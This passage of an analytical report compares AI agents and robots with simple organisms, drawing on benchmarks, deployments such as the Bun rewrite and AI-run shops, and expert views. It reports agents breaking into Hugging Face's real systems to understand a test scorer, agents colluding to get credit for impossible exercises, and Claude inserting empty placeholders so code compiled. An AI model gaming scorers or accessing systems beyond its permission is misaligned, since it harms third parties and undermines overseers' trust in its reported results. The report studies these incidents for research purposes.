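Astra's 99.9% score measures something different. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each.

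The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarizes the record when it gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the standard harness as the way to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter as a way to see what a model can do with its maker's tools.

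Memory made a larger difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with the reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness, which it reached at the maximum setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if only the model had changed. When OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with the same two memory features, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

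There is a good argument for counting the higher score, because a person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and the human testers kept their memories. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all of a company's customers and weren't developed for this test. But ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The 62.7% score is the better measure of progress since March, but the 99.9% score is more relevant to which environments a complete AI system can now handle, since people normally use these models with a memory.

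Astra also played efficiently, needing fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter. This baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. In the standard harness, Astra kept track of a game by writing notes in a shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the steps it still had to take. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so the trial measures the model and its programs together.

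The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

Some of the rise may come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. It noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones. This makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out, since a company could generate a very large number of its own games and train a model on them.

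Unlike an organism that has to discover what is good for it, the model receives its final goal in the prompt: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It still has to discover what winning consists of, which is a subgoal. That is more than most of the animal tests required, and more than Atari agents had to do, since they received points when they did well.

The games are hard environments in some of the ways listed in the section on complexity and easy in others. They hide their rules, and some contain guards or other moving opponents. But the same action in the same state always has the same result, and nothing moves while the model is thinking. ARC Prize itself calls the games "closed-ended" and says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A worm's soil is harder in these respects, although a worm placed in one of the games would presumably learn nothing about it.

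### Office work on a computer

Computer-use benchmarks test AI agents in an environment that people also work in. Tasks in earlier benchmarks were mostly short and confined to one program. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses complete pieces of professional work, in which the agent must handle realistic files, use specialised software and carry information between programs. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026).

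In June 2026, AI agents fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The benchmark also scores partial completion. If an agent gets nine of a task's ten equally weighted parts right, the task adds 0.9 to the partial-completion total and nothing to the full-completion total. Agents with a low full-completion score can therefore still have done a lot of useful work, although some partly correct work, such as an invoice with one wrong amount, may be worse than none.

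The result predates GPT-6 Astra and may be badly out of date, given how quickly scores rose on ARC-AGI-3. It is also a single score, so it can't show a trend. Later results will need careful interpretation too. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* could type commands as well as click on the screen, while most of the official comparison systems worked only through the screen. The same language model also controlled the agent, served as the evaluator, and played the user who answered the agent's questions.

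The environment is also more controlled than the open internet. The agent works on a simulated computer with imitation websites, so it can't send a real email to the wrong person. But the tasks require it to move between programs, which a video game or a maze doesn't, and in June agents still failed to finish most of them.

### How long a task can be

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, which is to run each model about eight times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to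 write such a curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of success, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7, the model would succeed at about 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

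The horizon measures task length by how long the work takes a person, not by how long the model runs. A model with a 60-minute horizon may complete an hour-long task in five minutes, or work for ten minutes and fail.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. This is at least 274 times as long, which means the horizon doubled about every four and a half months over those three years. When METR published the method in 2025, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said that progress might have sped up since 2024.

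METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current figures, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results provide little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The Mythos result is therefore strong evidence that Mythos has a much longer horizon than GPT-4, but not enough to determine whether that horizon is 16 hours or 60.

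Length is only part of what makes a task hard. If the curve above held for all kinds of work, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at about 91% of tasks that take 1.6 hours. But agents fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, about half of which take less than 1.6 hours. Different models and stricter marking may explain some of the difference. Even so, a horizon measured on software tasks probably doesn't apply to work that depends on finding the right button in an unfamiliar program.

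The time horizon is mainly relevant to how far ahead a goal reaches, one of the theory section's questions about goals. By that standard, AI agents have moved well beyond simple organisms. A worm searching for food reacts to what it senses now and what it sensed minutes ago, while an agent on a 16-hour software task may have to choose a design whose faults appear only near the end.

### Tasks that end

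All of these tasks end, whereas an organism has needs throughout its life. Some of SIMA 2's tests require the agent to do very little once it has completed the task, and its training included examples of standing still after finishing. This is sensible for an assistant, but a bee that stopped foraging after its first flower would starve, and so would its colony if the other bees did the same.

People also decide in advance what counts as success, and nothing else affects the score. Some of SIMA 2's tests check for text that the game displays when a player has, for example, collected wood. An agent that destroyed a village while collecting the wood could still pass. For a worm, anything that affects its survival matters, even if no biologist has identified it.

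Failure also has little consequence in ARC-AGI-3, where a player can restart a level and needs only some extra actions to recover from losing a life. The designers argue that counting actions also accounts for risk, because a player that acts less is exposed to fewer dangers. But under this rule, a reckless player that loses a life and quickly recovers can outscore a careful one that takes a longer route. A worm that eats the wrong bacteria may die, so it has reason to avoid some gambles that would benefit it on average.

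Finally, long tasks may involve only one goal. A programmer can spend 16 hours fixing a fault and know the work is done when one test passes. The agent has to form many subgoals, but none competes with the final goal the way a worm's hunger competes with its need to avoid drying out. The small models in BioBlue failed to balance just two quantities for 100 steps, a task that would take a person minutes. Researchers could also repeat that experiment with each new generation of models, raising the number of quantities from two to five and then to ten.

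## Observation of AI agents and robots in use

AI agents now work in software companies, shops and research laboratories, and some robots work on public roads. Unlike in a benchmark, nobody has checked in advance that a task is possible, and mistakes can cost money or affect other people. Records of this work are less tidy than test scores, but some cover weeks or months and show who decided what the system should do.

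### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this often wasted memory and occasionally crashed Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used Claude to translate it into Rust. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects many of these mistakes.

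The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At public prices, using the model would have cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents a line.

The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions down in a guide.
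2. Copies of Claude translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and 64 copies working at once fixed them.
4. Further copies fixed failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

At most stages, one copy did the work and at least two others reviewed it for faults. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning.

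About two minutes into the full translation, the copies began to interfere with each other's unfinished work, and Sumner had to restrict the commands they could use. Later, when he wanted all the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compile but leave out code the finished program needs. Sumner solved this by giving the reviewers a stricter rule. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

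A program of this size is a complex environment by most of the features in the section on complexity, but it gave the agents unusually good feedback. They could judge their progress by the number of remaining errors, much as a worm can by a strengthening smell of bacteria, and the test suite made more than a million checks. Even so, 19 known faults got through. In one, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used at least 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

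Sumner divided the project into thousands of small pieces that other copies could check, so no single copy had to follow a year-long plan. The project's size, a year's work for three engineers, is therefore a different kind of measure from the 16-hour time horizon METR found for Claude Mythos Preview.

Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company hadn't yet released. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked part of his story by searching inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files. The translated Bun is therefore in everyday use, but his search doesn't confirm the cost or how much supervision the work needed.

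### Agents that run shops

A shop manager has to guess what customers want, with no test suite to check those guesses, and some customers will try to take advantage. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. According to Willison, the model was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

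An AI agent called Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss, and it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

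Anthropic also added a second agent as Claudius's manager, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". They nearly agreed to an onion contract that is illegal under US law. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

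The improvement may be partly due to an easier environment. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a similar machine into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, found painters and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna scheduled nobody for the opening day and had to persuade one of the two employees to come in at the last minute. *An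 AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written.

The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. In September, five months after the opening, a visitor from the news site SFGate found the shop still open but without customers.

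Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an encouraging account of the café after two weeks. But by November, it was making fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days, running the language model cost at least as much as customers spent.

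These agents deal with suppliers, staff, customers and the law, a much wider environment than a worm's. Many of their failures came from losing track of earlier decisions or being too eager to please, and Anthropic suspects that much of this eagerness comes from training models to be helpful. We can't tell from Luna's losses how it compares with a human manager, because nobody gave a person the same lease and budget. Andon Labs' founders didn't expect the shop to make much money.

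The businesses also depended on outside support to survive. A bee colony would starve if it kept using more energy than its foragers brought home, but Luna's shop could stay open for months without customers because the founders of Andon Labs wanted to find out where AI managers fail.

Agents have worked without human help in narrower settings. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, agents traded employees' belongings in a Slack channel without going back to the employees for approval. These agents only had to bargain, whereas Luna also had to keep a building staffed and stocked.

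### Who chooses the work

People chose the final goal in all of these cases. An AI system that does research would have more room to choose for itself, since a researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight-hour day its human researchers worked.

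People still decide OpenAI's research priorities and which results to pursue. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. The agents also needed steering within tasks. Over six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

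OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

Anthropic rates AI involvement in its work on a scale from AL0, which means none, to AL5, which means full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

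The rise from 1% to 26% therefore means that Claude can do more with a goal after someone supplies it. At AL5, Claude would also have to identify the problem, as a foraging bee does in its own small domain when it looks for flowers. Even then, choosing a problem might only be a subgoal of building better AI, a final goal that Anthropic had chosen.

Both companies measured their own systems. They benefit if investors believe their research is speeding up, but they also have a reason to emphasise human control, so an outsider can't easily tell which way these interests would bias the figures.

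### When agents went beyond their task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had assigned them those systems as targets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes METR as saying that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that marked the test. Much of the agents' discussion was about exercises that seemed impossible and how to get credit for them anyway. The investigators also thought the agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers.

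The simplest explanation is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too far. They had to pass a test, so finding out how the scorer worked became a subgoal, and they pursued it on systems they had no permission to access. This explanation doesn't require any goal beyond passing the test. Claude did something similar but harmless in the Bun project, where it wrote empty placeholders that satisfied the compiler without producing a working program.

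But OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the exercises, not just to get credit for them. Reinforcement learning often uses automatic scorers to give rewards, so training may have left the agents with a general tendency to satisfy scorers, even when the people who set the task would object. If that tendency persists under varied conditions, it is a goal by the definition in the first section, though nobody intended it. Like a worm's hunger, it would come from the process that shaped the agent rather than from the agent's choice, but it wouldn't help the agent continue to exist.

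A single incident isn't enough to show which explanation is right. About 1,200 agents took part in the test, but they exchanged messages, so they don't count as 1,200 independent trials. Researchers could give such agents similar exercises in a sealed environment, with and without a scorer, and compare how often they leave the permitted area. If the agents stayed within it when there was no scorer, a learned goal of satisfying scorers would become more likely, although an assigned goal of passing the test could produce the same result. It would help to separate these two explanations if researchers also told the agents that a score obtained by leaving the area would not count as a pass.

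### Cars and household robots

Software agents can restart after most mistakes, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass or hitting a cyclist. A robot also has to carry its own energy supply.

Waymo's driverless taxis drive in city traffic, where they have to predict what people will do. They still get human help. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The assistants respond to requests from the cars but don't steer them. This ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its taxi service, said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

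During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars blocked traffic while waiting for help from human assistants. The cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they went through more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But some cars requested confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind.

Sarma and colleagues claimed in 2018 that the fruit fly navigates on a minuscule fraction of the power an autonomous vehicle uses, and the gap is still large. In 2023 Soumya Sudhakar and colleagues at MIT used a figure of 840 watts for a driverless car's computer. A honeybee's whole body, including its muscles, uses about 45 milliwatts in flight, so the car's computer uses nearly 19,000 times as much. Unlike the bee, though, the car has to obey traffic laws and anticipate other drivers.

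Household robots are less advanced. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot that it planned to deliver from 2026. When Joanna Stern tried it for the *Wall Street Journal*, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. 1X says the robot can do some chores alone and that company staff can take over remotely for others. The battery lasts about four hours.

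That test took place before deliveries began, so the robots that customers received may be more capable than the one tested. In November 2025 another company, Physical Intelligence, reported that its robot had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. A robot vacuum cleaner is much less versatile but more self-reliant in one respect, because it returns to its charger when its battery runs low. This is a simple form of homeostasis, though someone still has to free it when it gets stuck.

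### A flying robot and a honeybee

Kevin Chen's group at MIT has built some of the most capable insect-sized flying robots. In January 2025 it reported a 750-milligram robot that could hover for 1,000 seconds (nearly 17 minutes). The table compares this robot with a honeybee. The group did the damage tests in 2023 on an earlier version.

| | MIT's flying robot | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | indoors, with cameras tracking its position and a separate computer controlling it | outdoors, often kilometres from the hive, but not in cold or heavy rain |
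| Human help | people prepare, power and supervise each flight | none needed to fly or forage |
| Energy | electricity through a wire | nectar that bees collect themselves |
| Damage | could fly with a fifth of a wing tip missing; people used a laser to repair badly damaged artificial muscles | flies with worn wings by changing its wingbeat; can heal small wounds but can't regrow a wing |

The robot is most like the bee in how it copes with damage, since both can keep flying with a damaged wing and neither can grow a new one. They differ most in operating conditions. A bee navigates with its own eyes and brain, while the robot depends on equipment around the room.

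A robot can fly about as efficiently as a bee and still be unable to operate independently. In 2019 Noah Jafferis and colleagues at Harvard flew a 259-milligram robot on power from its own solar cells. It used 110 to 120 milliwatts, or about 0.44 milliwatts per milligram, compared with about 0.45 for a 100-milligram bee. But it needed light about three times as strong as sunlight and flew for less than a second at a time. It also couldn't look for a brighter place when the light was too weak, something Walter's robot tortoises could do in 1949.

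### Failures and helpers that go unreported

The Stockholm café shows how early reports can mislead. Anyone who read about it only in May would have thought that an AI agent could run a successful café, but a new business may attract customers at first simply because an AI runs it. We also don't know how many companies tried a project like Bun's and abandoned it. The company that sells the model has a reason to publicize a success, and failed translations may go unreported.

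Human support is easy to overlook even when companies disclose it. SFist's headline describes Andon Market as "completely run by AI", but people signed the lease, helped with the permits and guaranteed the employees' pay. In Project Vend, people stocked the shelves and got Claudius out of bad deals. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. Counting only the agents' decisions would leave out most of this work.

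A company can also miss serious failures by its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Wijk and colleagues then had six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions from the published version, except where they noted otherwise. Even after their report and OpenAI's own, OpenAI hadn't answered some questions, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

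Routine failures are too numerous for people to examine. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or over 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic checks, and people looked at about 50 of the most urgent. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, but outsiders can't find out how many. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected AI behaviour and began with six, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

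Biologists also publish successes more readily than failures, but other laboratories can order the same strain of worm and repeat the experiment. Outsiders can't repeat the Bun translation with the prerelease model Sumner used, or repeat Luna's first week with nobody ready to step in.

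## Expert judgement: ranking AI against animals

The physicist Michio Kaku has compared AI to a cockroach, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared it to a house cat. Richard Sutton thinks AI researchers should try to understand squirrels. Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, doubts that language models should be classed with animals at all.

Of these animals, only the cockroach is a simple organism as defined in the first section. A system less capable than a cat could still be more capable than a bee, so LeCun's comparison doesn't establish how AI compares with insects.

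### Cockroaches and cats

A reader of the website Big Think asked Kaku whether quantum computing would make self-aware AI more likely. Kaku replied that the most advanced robots had the intelligence of a cockroach, then lowered this to "a lobotomized, mentally challenged cockroach". His answer is at least seven years old, since a later Big Think article quotes it and describes a Boston Dynamics robot dog as not yet in production, and that robot launched commercially in 2019.

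Kaku told Nautilus that robots belong on the first level of a scale of consciousness, together with cockroaches. He put monkeys and other social animals higher because they also have emotions. Humans rank higher still because they also understand time, whereas a dog can learn tricks but can't be taught what tomorrow means.

AI agents don't fit this scale. Luna, the AI shop manager, planned its employees' shifts in advance, though not very well. It had some grasp of the future, which Kaku attributes only to humans, but we have no good evidence that it had a monkey's emotions.

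The later Big Think article concluded that no AI was smarter than any living animal, because AI has no survival drives. It also judged that the robot dog moved better than most cats and dogs, so its conclusion depends on ranking survival drives above anything a machine does well.

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has compared AI with cats for years. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) discusses a February 2023 post in which he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before that of a human. According to Mind Matters, he argued in late 2024 that cats have a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and that the leading AI systems had none of these.

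As of late 2026, GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games makes it hard to deny that the best AI systems can reason and plan.

LeCun repeated the comparison at a conference in Paris in 2026, this time basing it mainly on physical tasks. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that machines can't do what a 10-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do". The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his evidence that there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. Since cats can't do housework or drive either, these examples show only that AI falls short of people. To compare AI with a cat, researchers would have to test a robot on something cats do, such as jumping onto a crowded shelf or catching a mouse.

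### Predicting what will happen

LeCun's main reason is that language models lack a world model. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he defined a world model as a system that predicts what state of the world will follow from the current state and an imagined action. An agent with a world model can plan by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result.

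Yann LeCun thinks the method language models use is unsuited to predicting video. A language model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, which might contain 100,000 words. It couldn't do the same for every possible next frame of a video, since even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels has 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, possible versions. Most of the detail in a real scene, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is also unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, converts the video into a more abstract description and predicts only that. According to French Tech Journal, JEPA models can already detect physically impossible events in videos.

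LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He compares the roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of public text on the internet with what a child sees by the age of four. A four-year-old who has been awake 11 hours a day has had about 58 million seconds of experience, so the two amounts are equal if the child takes in about 1.7 megabytes a second. But a summer honeybee lives only about six weeks and still finds its way home, so the amount an animal has seen can't fully explain what it can do.

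Sutton agrees that language models lack a world model. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that one can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton answered that this isn't a real prediction, because the model won't change if the user replies differently.

In 2026 Sutton went further, saying in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that no AI system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he expected there might be a counterexample. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, is one. It learned to predict the results of its moves in Go, chess and Atari games and used the predictions to plan. Javed, Sutton's former student, made the narrower claim that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered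 for itself. This claim is harder to check, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as an abstraction.

Researchers could test for a world model by letting a system act in an unfamiliar place and scoring its predictions of what each action will do. But a poor score wouldn't show that AI ranks below a worm, because a worm can follow a smell to food with little or no model of the physical world.

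### Learning after training

Sutton's other main complaint is that language models stop learning when their training ends. He told Sequoia Capital that users can talk to a model all day but its weights never change. Patel found it interesting that AI systems can solve mathematical problems that almost no animal can, yet can't learn continually as all mammals do. Simple organisms also learn continually, like the worms that learned to avoid harmful bacteria.

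If Sutton is right, AI falls short even of a worm in this respect. But "never" is too strong. Javed accepted that the coding company Cursor updates its models' weights using data from many users at once, and SIMA 2 improved at a game by training on its own attempts. Models also adapt to the text they are processing. Karpathy adds that developers increasingly give them files of notes, which carry lessons from one session to the next without changing the weights.

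Javed's objection to Cursor's method is that it requires many users, while an animal learns from a single stream of experience. If engineers adjust a whole network after each new example, it loses much of what it knew before. Sutton and Javed think they can solve this in two ways:

- Give each weight its own learning speed. Most weights would then barely move in response to a new example, so old knowledge would survive.
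- Keep adding new units with random weights, so that the network has fresh material to learn with.

They haven't yet shown that this works at the scale of today's language models.

Researchers could usefully test a system by giving it a long series of related tasks to see whether it gets faster, then changing the rules to see how quickly it recovers. They should run the test both with and without letting the system keep notes. Whether the system stores its lessons in its weights or in a file matters little for comparing which environments it can handle, as long as it uses them at the right time.

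### Goals from outside

Sutton thinks that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and he told Patel that language models don't have one. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, or piece of text. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because predicting the text doesn't influence it. But he accepted that a model solving a mathematical problem has, in a way, been given the goal of finding a proof.

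That exception covers much of what AI agents now do. An agent that fixes a fault in a program changes the program, and it usually keeps trying if its first attempt fails. For most users, it therefore has a goal by the definition Sutton adopted in 2016. His objection is stronger against a language model that only predicts text.

Other critics make the weaker claim that AI's goals aren't its own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that language models have no self-generated desires. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe AI's goals as "imposed by its makers", much as Daeyeol Lee does. But not choosing its goals doesn't distinguish AI from a worm, which didn't choose its hunger either.

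Researchers could test for unprompted goals by giving agents resources but no instructions, as in TerraLingua, and recording which outcomes they reliably bring about. They would have to repeat the test with different prompts and surroundings. Even a stable result wouldn't show whether the agent had made the goal its own in Lee's sense.

### Animals and ghosts

Sutton mentioned squirrels to explain what researchers should study, not to rank AI against animals. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, since language is only "a small veneer". He also said that "squirrels don't go to school", arguing that animals don't learn by being shown the correct output, which is how language models learn from text.

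*Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) replied a few days later. Karpathy agreed that animals don't learn this way but doubted that animals are a good model for AI, because they don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn this by moving its muscles at random, so evolution must have built most of the ability into its brain. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate human documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He thinks this produces something more like a ghost than an animal, an imperfect copy of what people have written.

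His argument applies even more clearly to a worm. The DNA of *C. elegans* has about 100 million letters, which can hold 200 million bits. It takes fewer than 17 bits to specify which two of the 302 neurons a connection joins, so a list of all 7,000 connections would need less than 120,000 bits. The worm's DNA therefore has ample room for its whole wiring diagram, although it may not store the wiring as a list. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to list the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> or more synapses.

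In the later interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that training on text gives models both facts and general methods for solving problems. He suspected that the facts hold models back, because models rely on them too much and do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet.

A different origin doesn't place AI above or below any animal. Karpathy thinks language models might become more like animals with further training, or might diverge from them permanently, as aeroplanes did from birds. Researchers could find out which by testing successive models on tasks that animals find easy, such as avoiding a shock that follows a signal, as well as on mathematics.

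### Intelligence as more than one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the idea behind all these rankings, that we can order minds from less to more intelligent. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and an agent can be good with some and hopeless with others.
2. Being good at one kind of task is often a poor guide to being good at another, especially when we compare different species.
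3. Any single score therefore depends on how we weight the goals and environments, and, as with Goertzel's measure, no set of weights is clearly the right one.

On this view, "as clever as an insect" has no fixed meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. Schneider warns that AI might become superhuman in many ways without ever resembling a normal person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this uneven mix of abilities "strange intelligence". An octopus's mind is already stranger to us than a dog's, but an octopus, unlike an AI system, still has to find food and a mate.

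They also think it would be unfair to put a server running a language model in a desert without power and call it unintelligent, since people would do badly in deep space. That is reasonable for intelligence in general, but finding energy is one of the main problems organisms solve, so a comparison with organisms should include it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument still allows some rankings. If one agent is at least as good as another at everything we compare, and better at something, it ranks higher however we weight the abilities. They accept that chess programs and driverless cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

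As the list of abilities grows, it becomes rare for one agent to be better at all of them. Suppose two agents are equally likely to be better at any given ability, and the abilities are unrelated. The chance that one of them is better at all n abilities is 2 × (1/2)<sup>n</sup>, which is about 6% for five abilities and 0.2% for ten. The chance would be higher if being better at one ability made an agent more likely to be better at the others.

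The result also depends on which abilities we compare. A honeybee is better than an Atari program at navigating, foraging and looking after itself, but the program is probably better at Breakout, so the bee wins on everything only if we leave out the kind of task the program was built for. Likewise, an AI agent can write software, but unlike a worm, it can't feed itself. We can compare AI and animals on each ability, but those comparisons don't give us an overall ranking.

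### Uneven ability

Mitchell reaches a similar conclusion from the mistakes that language models make. In people, she writes, one skill often predicts similar skills, but AI's abilities are "jagged". In her example, from researchers at Apple, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a little small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. In 2025 all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

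Those models are now old, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. But leading models from early 2026 had uneven results on CheeseBench, doing well in mazes and poorly in the shuttle box.

Insects' abilities are uneven too. A moth that can navigate at night will circle a lamp, and MaBouDi's bees chose the card with more edge when they should have had no preference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions, yet no one concludes that they lack general intelligence. A strange mistake or a brilliant success is therefore weak evidence about a system's overall level.

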